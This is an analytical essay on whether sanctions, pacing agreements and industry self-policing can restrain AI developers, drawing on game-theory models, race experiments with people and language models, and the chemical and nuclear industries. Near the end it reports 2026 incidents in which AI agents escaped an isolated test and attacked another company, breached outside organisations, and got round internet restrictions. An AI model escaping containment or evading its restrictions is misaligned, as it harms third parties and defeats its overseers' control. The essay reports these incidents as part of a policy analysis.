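The two sets of models seem to disagree, partly because "low" risk means something different in each. Local sanctions add most in the 2013 model when the perceived risk is low, but fines do harm in the race model when the actual risk is low. A risk of 0.2 is well above the break-even level of 0.075 in the 2013 model but below the race model's 0.33. At 0.2, the players in the 2013 model had good reason to want everyone to contribute, and sanctions helped them do it. Sanctions can therefore be worthwhile even if everyone judges the risk correctly.

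The case is different when developers think the risk is below the break-even level. Suppose the players in the four-player game believe that the risk is 5%. They expect to keep 3.8 between them if nobody contributes, and 3.7 if three of them do. As far as they can tell, a fine would make them poorer. Whether they are right depends on the actual risk:

| Actual risk | Total if nobody contributes | Total if three contribute | Effect of making three contribute |
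|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.88 | 3.7 | Loss of 0.18 |
| 5% | 3.80 | 3.7 | Loss of 0.10 |
| 30% | 2.80 | 3.7 | Gain of 0.90 |

When developers perceive so little risk, the case for sanctions depends on the actual risk being higher than they think. Anyone who proposes fines therefore needs evidence that developers underestimate the risk.

Developers may also judge the probability of a disaster correctly but count only their own losses. A company can lose no more than everything it has, even if the public loses many times as much. It will behave as if the risk were smaller than it is for society, just as players in Chen and colleagues' study contributed less when they had less to lose. Sanctions can correct for this without anyone needing to forecast the risk better than the company does.

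Better information is a more direct remedy for mistaken beliefs about risk. In the 2013 model, raising the perceived risk from 0.2 to 0.5 under a global institution increased the share of successful groups far more than switching to local institutions at 0.2 did. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore do more than better-designed fines. But evidence might also show that the risk is lower than people feared, and it doesn't address losses that fall on others.

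Low perceived risk also makes sanctions harder to set up, because people who see no danger have little reason to pay for an enforcer. Local bodies are easier to start in this case because they need far fewer worried people than a global body does.

### Restraint without fines

Developers who watch one another may slow down without any sanctioning body. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than the rate at which a firm's capabilities advance at full speed. If the more capable firm's capabilities exceed safety knowledge, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

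Each firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and falls with its rival's, at a lower rate β. The firms can race, or pace themselves so that their capabilities stay level with safety. The result depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. Because the hazard can rise as capabilities move further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into a single "effective" rate that would give racing the same value.

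When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because two firms that race together increase their profits faster than two that pace, and the danger is too small to cancel this gain. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety progress makes restraint possible at lower hazards.

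In the middle range, the threat of a race replaces a fine. Each firm paces because it expects its rival to start racing otherwise. The threat costs nothing while both comply, but it does not protect against both firms making the same mistake about the danger. With the first set of numbers, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever the firms are ahead of safety, pacing is worth about 16% more to each firm than racing. If both wrongly believe that the hazard is 0.4, they will race anyway.

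Restraint also depends on where the firms start. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leading firm may lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing. Like the race model, this one includes only the firms' own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm to society.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. In one version, a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay, so it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is in the middle range and never rises above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. The less dangerous they think the race is, the shorter the delay has to be. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the maximum delay is about 0.61 of the time a firm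 at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is only about 0.09. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing with any delay.

### What developers' statements say about the risk

Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 people had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. The letter's title describes them as employees of frontier AI companies.

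The model allows a rough inference about how much danger AI leaders see, though it does not give a probability. A firm that believed the hazard was below the lower cutoff would prefer a race to joint restraint, so it would have no reason to ask for a slowdown. A firm that believed the hazard was above the upper cutoff would gain by slowing down on its own, even if its rivals kept racing. Leaders who sincerely want everyone to slow down but will not do so alone are therefore behaving like firms that believe the hazard is between the two cutoffs.

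Their sincerity is open to question. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies, which would give those companies a reason to exaggerate the danger. The signatures are less open to this objection. They show that many insiders are worried, but because people chose whether to sign, they are weak evidence of what the typical researcher or the public thinks.

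Even a sincere estimate of the risk might not settle what to do. Gan calculated scenarios with starting risks of 25% and 75%. In a short race with s = 1.5, fines harm the developers at a risk of 25% and help them at 75%. If outsiders stand to lose nine times the value of the prize, both risks are far above the break-even level. A disagreement about fines may therefore be as much about whose losses count as about the probability.

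AI agents were involved in several security incidents in the summer of 2026, before Amodei and the other leaders spoke out in September. The incidents may have raised the leaders' estimates of the risk, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The employees' statement dates from July, and safety research was already a large part of some signatories' work. Measuring the effect would require estimates from the same people before and after the incidents. The incidents could also have changed behaviour without changing anyone's estimate. In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, so a public scare could make restraint easier by showing each company that the others are worried too.

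## Do these results hold for a few AI developers who share one catastrophe?

The 2013 model comparing local and global sanctions had 100 players, and each group of four faced its own disaster. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and a catastrophe caused by one company could harm the others. With so few players, local sanctions lose nearly all the advantage they had in the model. A shared catastrophe is also a reason to prefer sanctions that reach every developer.

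### Eight players instead of a hundred

Suppose eight developers form groups of four at random and the rest of the model stays the same. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report this case, but their rules determine the fines. If one developer is a punisher, a free-rider has a 3 in 7 chance of sharing a group with it. The expected local fine is then 0.3 × 3/7, or about 0.129, which exceeds the contribution of 0.1. A global institution needs a quarter of the population to be punishers, which here is only two developers.

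| | 100 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|
| Punishers needed for an expected local fine above 0.1 | 13 | 1 |
| Punishers needed for a global institution | 25 | 2 |

The global institution still needs about twice as many punishers as local institutions do, but with eight players that means finding one more, which is far easier than finding 12 more in a population of 100. If a lone punisher starts among free-riders at a perceived risk of 0.2, and strategies change only by copying, punishers in a population of 100 have less than a one in a million chance of multiplying to 25 before they die out. With eight players, their chance of reaching two is about 34% under the global institution. It is about 50% under local institutions, because the fines cost the average free-rider almost exactly what the punisher pays. Once there are two punishers, the global institution is stronger, since it fines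 every free-rider 0.3, while the expected local fine is about 0.21.

Random groups also describe AI developers poorly, because developers' groups would probably last for years and follow national borders or existing partnerships. A lone punisher in a fixed group of four can punish only the same three companies, not the four in the other group. If careful developers choose one another as partners, their institution may have nobody to fine, while the careless ones stay outside it.

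### When one failure hurts everyone

In the 2013 model, 56.6% of groups with local institutions reached their target when the perceived risk was 0.2. If everyone's safety depended on two such groups both succeeding, and they succeeded independently, everyone would be safe only about 32% of the time. This figure is only illustrative. Groups drawn from one population tend to succeed or fail together, which would raise it, and a shared risk would also change what each player gains from contributing.

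How sharing one catastrophe changes the developers' incentives depends on how their risks combine. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyzes a game in which two players decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Each player who goes ahead causes expected damage of r to both. Setting the private gain from going ahead to 1 reproduces the results.

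If the damages add up and r is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If a second player adds no damage and r is 3/2, the game is a stag hunt. Neither player wants to go ahead alone, but once one does, the other does better by following.

The risks of a single catastrophe combine in a way that lies between these two cases. Two developers that each run an independent risk of 10% create a joint risk of 19%, which is nearly the sum. Two that each run an independent risk of 90% create a joint risk of 99%, so the second adds little to the danger from the first. When the risks are low, the situation is therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint may need sanctions. When they are high, each developer may hold back if it believes that the other will.

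A single careless developer might also be enough to cause the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, and expects too little care because most of the cost would fall on competitors. The collective-risk dilemma can represent this with a target that requires everyone to contribute. With a contribution of 0.1, the perceived risk above which contributing is worthwhile then depends heavily on trust:

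| Chance that each other developer contributes | Separate group of four | All eight share one risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 21% |
| 80% | 20% | 48% |
| 70% | 29% | Never worthwhile |

Once the perceived risk exceeds 10%, a developer that is sure the others will spend on safety has no reason to free-ride, because its own failure would endanger everyone. The obstacle is doubt about whether the others will spend, which grows with each additional developer whose failure would endanger everyone. Sanctions can reduce that doubt, but only if they apply to all of those developers.

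### How far the sanctions reach

Bodnar and Salathé (2012), in *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, modelled sanctions that have a shorter reach than the shared good. Players on a grid play a public goods game with others within a certain distance, but they can punish only those within a second distance, which may be shorter. They can also stay out of the game for a fixed income. The main variable is coverage, the probability that two randomly chosen players in the same game can punish each other.

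Under their payoff rules, a small change in reach can have a large effect. Suppose contributing costs 1 and each punisher within reach takes 0.3 from a free-rider. With three punishers in reach, a free-rider loses 0.9 and is still better off free-riding. With a fourth, it loses 1.2 and would do better to contribute.

Pool punishment needs a longer reach because its supporters pay their fee even when there is nobody nearby to fine. If the fee is 0.5, a player who leaves the pool and free-rides saves 1.5, so deterring that player takes six punishers within reach. Bodnar and Salathé found that neither peer nor pool punishment protected the shared good when coverage was low. When pools also fined people who didn't pay the fee, peer punishment prevailed at medium coverage and pool punishment at high coverage, with abrupt transitions between them. They conclude that sanctions with a longer reach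 always benefit the commons.

This result seems to contradict the 2013 one because each model leaves out a different part of the problem. In Bodnar and Salathé's model, an institution with a longer reach needs no minimum number of supporters and charges each of them the same fee. In the 2013 model, larger institutions are harder to start, but one group's failure never harms another. A worldwide AI safety body would be harder to start than a local one but more useful once it existed, and neither model includes that combination.

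Average coverage can also hide the most dangerous gap. If eight developers form two separate blocs of four, coverage is 43%. If they form blocs of six and two, coverage rises to 57%. With the fines in the example, each developer in the larger bloc could lose up to 1.5 and would have good reason to contribute. The two in the smaller bloc could lose only 0.3 each, so they would free-ride, and in a shared catastrophe their failure to contribute might be enough to harm everyone.

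### Small groups without punishment

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, used the collective-risk dilemma to study when AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines. One survey had found at least 84 such guidelines. The model has a population of 100 researchers in groups of up to 20, such as laboratories or university departments. It has five parameters: the size of the group, the cost of following the guidelines, the share of members who must follow them, the perceived risk of a loss if too few do (r), and the share of their endowment that members would then lose (m).

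The payoffs are the same as in the four-player game without punishment, except that the product rm replaces r. A 10% chance of losing everything therefore has the same effect as a certain loss of 10%.

Cooperation did better in small groups because each member's choice was more likely to decide the outcome. The payoffs show the size of this effect when half the members must cooperate, each of the others does so with a probability of one half, and rm is 0.5:

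| Group size | Chance that one member's choice is decisive | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 8 | 27% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.09 |

LaCroix and Mohseni draw five conclusions. Guidelines should cost little to follow, and small, decentralised groups should adopt them. People should be free to choose which agreements they join, so that willing cooperators can find one another. Estimates of the risk and its consequences should be accurate. Finally, a package of proposals may fail where a single proposal would succeed, because everyone who signs must accept the whole package.

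These conclusions support small agreements but not local sanctions, because the model includes no punishment, which LaCroix and Mohseni mention only as a possible addition. The model also assumes that each group bears only its own losses. Eight developers who shared one catastrophe would in effect be a single group of eight, however many separate bodies they set up. According to the table, they would accept a cost of up to 0.14, which is less than a separate group of four would accept but more than a group of 20 would. Having fewer developers therefore makes cooperation easier even under one worldwide agreement.

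LaCroix and Mohseni's advice about risk is more doubtful. They suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, because failing to cooperate when it matters is worse than cooperating unnecessarily. But in Han and colleagues' race models, fines made developers worse off when the actual risk was low. LaCroix and Mohseni also doubt that conclusions from other social dilemmas apply fully to AI, and they describe their results as tentative hypotheses.

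### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when safety slows them down. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

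A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% of the time under both the 60% and 90% caps. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the results did not support it. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

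The prize may explain why the higher caps made so little difference. For a race of nine rounds, the average length, the rules imply these expected earnings per player:

| Cap on the setback risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Under the 90% cap, two Safe players earn more than eight times as much as two Unsafe ones. But a single Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Each player therefore has a strong incentive to be slightly less safe than the other, whatever the cap.

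In unplanned analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship was reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment did not assign players' histories at random, so these patterns may not be causal.

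The setback affected only the player who took the risk, and nobody could impose sanctions, so the experiment does not test local or global institutions. But how participants responded to rivals is relevant to both. If companies react the same way, one unsafe developer outside a local body could lead the body's members to cut corners on safety too. The body would then have to overcome that pressure as well as the temptation to free-ride.

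### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with language models in place of people and compared the results with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Most models tended to repeat a few patterns of play, whereas people varied widely. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, with about half of its move sequences fitting none of the common patterns.

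The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time under the 10% cap and 54% of the time under the 90% cap, while GPT-5-nano chose it 12% to 15% of the time at every level. In races with three, four and five players, the two OpenAI models that Pham and colleagues tested showed no consistent trend with group size. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of group size.

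These results are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave. Describing the company's executive in the instructions as more or less willing to take risks changed the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Anyone using language models to test sanctions on simulated developers would first need to rule out both problems.

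### Hidden conduct and unequal developers

The 2013 model assumes that everyone knows what everyone else has decided and that a working institution catches every free-rider. AI developers can hide their safety spending far more easily than the model assumes, and they may also hide their progress.

Imperfect detection weakens sanctions most when the expected fine is barely large enough. With eight players and one punisher, a local institution would have to catch 78% of the free-riders it covers to keep the expected fine above 0.1. With two punishers, it would have to catch 47%, and a global institution only a third. Local institutions could offset this disadvantage if they see more of what their members do, as the village officials Elinor Ostrom studied did. Companies that share staff, suppliers or testing facilities may notice a partner's shortcuts before a distant inspector does. But they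 are also competitors, so they have good reasons to keep one another out of their laboratories.

The model also gives every player the same endowment, but AI developers' resources differ greatly. Suppose one company controls 40% of the industry's resources and the target requires safety commitments from companies that hold three quarters of them. The other companies hold only 60%, so the largest one can block success. It could also fund a global institution alone if the institution needed support only from companies with a quarter of the resources. A fixed fine that deters a small laboratory might be trivial to this company. But exempting small developers would be unsafe if one of them could cause the catastrophe with far fewer resources.

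### Developers who plan ahead

Vasconcelos and colleagues had players copy one another because evidence shows that people's choices depend heavily on their peers. A few large companies with lawyers and strategists are more likely to consider how others will respond. The difference matters because the model's global institution collapses when punishers copy cooperators, who have higher payoffs, without foreseeing that free-riding will return.

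Suppose instead that eight developers first decide whether to fund the institution and then whether to contribute, and that they expect everyone to free-ride without it. At a perceived risk of 0.2, a developer whose tax the institution needs to survive ends up with 0.87 if it pays and can expect 0.8 if it refuses. Paying is worthwhile at any perceived risk above 0.13. Only two developers need to pay, and each would still prefer that two others did. But a developer can avoid paying in vain by promising to pay only if another does too, much as a treaty can take effect only after enough countries ratify it. Persuading two developers is a much smaller task than persuading 25.

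Planning ahead can also make a race harder to stop. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers compete to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. A catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, so the loss cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with letting a rival do so. Developers therefore race as if the danger did not exist, however large it is.

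This reasoning assumes the danger is the same whichever developer deploys first. If waiting allows safety work that makes a catastrophe less likely, the loss no longer cancels out, and a large enough danger can deter a developer. But waiting helps only if the rival waits too, so a sanction that binds one developer but not its main rival may do little to slow either.

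## Can AI developers police one another?

A few AI companies could set up their own sanctioning body without waiting for a government. American chemical manufacturers and nuclear power operators have tried to police themselves, each after an accident turned the public against the whole industry. For its first 15 years, the chemical programme relied on persuasion and let companies grade themselves. The nuclear operators inspected one another's plants, and after a bad result a company could lose money and its managers could lose their jobs.

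### A code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which King and Lenox evaluated in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). To remain a member, a company had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

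The codes listed things companies had to do but set no targets for how much they had to achieve. For example, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and nobody outside had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

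King and Lenox set out two views of what such a programme would do. In the hopeful view, executives would embarrass laggards at meetings, members would absorb new norms, and the best companies would teach the others. In the other, bad companies would join to hide behind the good ones' reputation, and members would adopt the codes on paper without making the effort to follow them.

To find out which was right, they used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size, industry and year. Companies that polluted more than comparable firms were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. In a second analysis, which compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no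 longer statistically significant. The second analysis relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so the results are better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but because of the companies that had not joined the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to these companies.

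Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found worse results using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. After correcting for the tendency of certain companies to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of cuts.

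Members' plants appear, however, to have had fewer accidents in the same years, by 0.66 per 100 plants a year under one statistical method and 2.99 under another. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, the code helped members do what was already in their interest. AI developers might similarly learn from one another how to make models reliable but still neglect dangers that fall mainly on the public.

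From 2005 the association required outside certification. Two studies of the years 1996 to 2010 found no benefit, although certification should have exposed companies that had adopted the codes only on paper. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities and detected no significant change in the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Both results may be because an auditor can check that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without checking how much waste it produces.

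The programme still exists. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Members had cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2% as more facilities reported them. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of either change the programme caused.

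### Grades in front of the other chief executives

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

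When the commission reported in 2011, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other operators who joined for only that inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report.

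Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and showed them everyone's grades. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A plant that received a 5 had to shut down, which had last happened in the late 1980s.

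Operators faced financial penalties as well as embarrassment. The plants bought insurance from an industry-owned mutual company, which could look at the grades and charged safer sites lower premiums. An operator that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and it would probably have lost its cover. This reduced second-order free-riding by making it hard for operators to stop paying for the inspectors. Members paid according to how many reactors they owned, and INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to just under $1 million per reactor.

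The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, provided the strongest sanction. INPO kept its grades from the public but told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting such problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to close. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan to restart it, which helped to remove several top executives in 1988, more than three years after the first reports.

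The National Commission credits INPO with helping to reduce emergency reactor shutdowns and radiation exposure. But no group of American reactors operated without INPO, so nobody can separate its effect from that of stricter federal rules and growing experience. In this respect, the evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not succeed.

King and Lenox draw on a 1994 study by Joseph Rees to explain why INPO might have done better. It had fewer members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish a company that ignored its peers. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company's conduct but have no stake in its success.

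AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they lack the operators' protection from competition. A nuclear operator that lent engineers to a struggling plant seldom risked losing customers to it. AI companies also have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, and American AI policy has no obvious counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant.

An industry body can have the expertise to set standards but the wrong incentives. The American Petroleum Institute wrote drilling standards that the government often adopted as regulations, but it was also the oil industry's chief lobbyist. Industry officials told the National Commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect what almost every operator could already achieve.

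### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The terms announced at its launch required members to develop advanced models, show a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint projects. In 2025 the Forum announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Like the early Responsible Care codes, these terms call for activity but don't set a level of safety. The founders announced no inspections, grades or fines.

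In May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise in Seoul by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next international summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

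On paper this limits results, which Responsible Care never did. But each company sets its own limit, measures its own risk and decides whether it has complied. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline. The signatories had not agreed on any penalty for missing it.

The consequences of an alleged breach have been mild. In August 2025 Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said that it was keeping its promises, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

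OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to INPO's method in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and both published the results. That gave each company a technically competent critic. But the models were already on sale, so their developers had already made the most important safety decisions, and neither company had agreed to change anything if its models did badly.

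### Which penalties do developers have?

A group of developers could expel a careless member, stop sharing information with it, withdraw its access to their models or criticise it in public. Only public criticism has clearly been used over safety. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report, according to TechCrunch. xAI published one the next month, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

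Expulsion from the Forum would damage a company's reputation, but the Forum could not expel xAI, which had never joined. Being cut off from information about threats would hurt a company more, but it would also make a careless company more dangerous, and if a catastrophe would affect everyone, its former partners would suffer too. INPO instead offered experts to plants with poor grades and left the financial penalty to the insurer.

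Withholding access to models is a more promising tool because it hurts a company's business without making that company's own systems less safe. Developers have already done this to one another for commercial reasons. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, Wired reported, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes the newer Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic formed to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Its members can use Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic has not released to the public. Anthropic could in principle require members to follow good safety practices. But then one developer would be judging its competitors, which is the conflict of interest that King and Lenox wanted to avoid by using outsiders.

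Insurance could make carelessness expensive for AI developers without giving their rivals that power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks. The insurer could inspect its customers, charge riskier ones more, refuse cover and pay for safety research. Competing insurers might underprice the risk to win business. But insurance also weakens a company's own incentive to be careful, so the insurer must monitor its customers well enough to make up for this.

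Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper and works for an AI insurance company, does not expect such an insurer to emerge on its own. He calls for laws that require developers to buy catastrophe cover and ban insurers owned by a single developer. Nuclear operators needed insurance, so they could threaten a departing member with the loss of its cover. AI developers that can operate without insurance don't have that reason to stay.

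### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's policy at that time contained a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the risk if a rival had already created the danger.

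Because of how separate risks combine, this reasoning is sound only if the danger from the first careless company is already very high. The clauses also let one developer's failure spread to the others. If eight developers had such a clause and each had an independent 10% chance of dropping its safeguards for its own reasons, there would be a 57% chance that at least one would do so and give the others an excuse to follow.

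A conditional promise can also deter rivals, as the threat of a race does. But a company that expects to win a race has little to fear from starting one, and each company decides for itself whether a rival has violated the promise's condition.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy, which had originally included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

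This condition has some support in theory. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which the firm behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits. A leader that is far enough ahead can therefore pause. But in the same equilibrium, two firms that are tied also pause together, as long as they have not gone too far beyond the safe level. Anthropic's condition does not provide for this. If two developers were tied and both followed the new rule, neither would have to stop, because neither would have a significant lead.

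### The summer and autumn of 2026

Developers did pause in 2026, but for reasons that had little to do with these clauses. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test of their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and suspended work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI says the training pause covered work intended for deployment and lasted two weeks. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

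Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during tests. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

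None of these companies waited for a rival to pause first. Each was responding to a danger in its own systems that was already public or soon would be, and that exposed it to lawsuits and angry customers. The pauses show that developers will accept delay when they would bear much of the harm themselves, but they are weaker evidence that developers would do so when the harm would fall on others. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

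Employees as well as executives called for joint restraint. The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", put pressure on the companies but did not commit any of them to anything.

Amodei called for slower development in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Holland & Knight divide his proposal into three steps. First, independent evaluators from organisations such as METR would work inside each company, with access to its systems and training similar to an employee's. They would check whether staff follow safety rules and report incidents as they happen, as supervisors do inside large banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer continued. The limits might also cover computing power and the use of AI to build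 better AI. The third step is worldwide coordination.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI, and later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord.

Embedded evaluators would meet the "informed" half of King and Lenox's description of informed outsiders, since they would have far better information than Responsible Care's auditors, who only visited. Whether they remained outsiders would depend on who paid them and who could dismiss them. They also could not impose penalties. INPO's inspectors could rely on the insurer and the NRC, and certification without such support had no measurable effect on the chemical industry.

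Evaluators' reports could still help if they went to other developers and not only to the board of the company being evaluated. An evaluator who could tell other developers that a company was secretly racing would shorten the delay that makes restraint hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### When cooperation looks like a cartel

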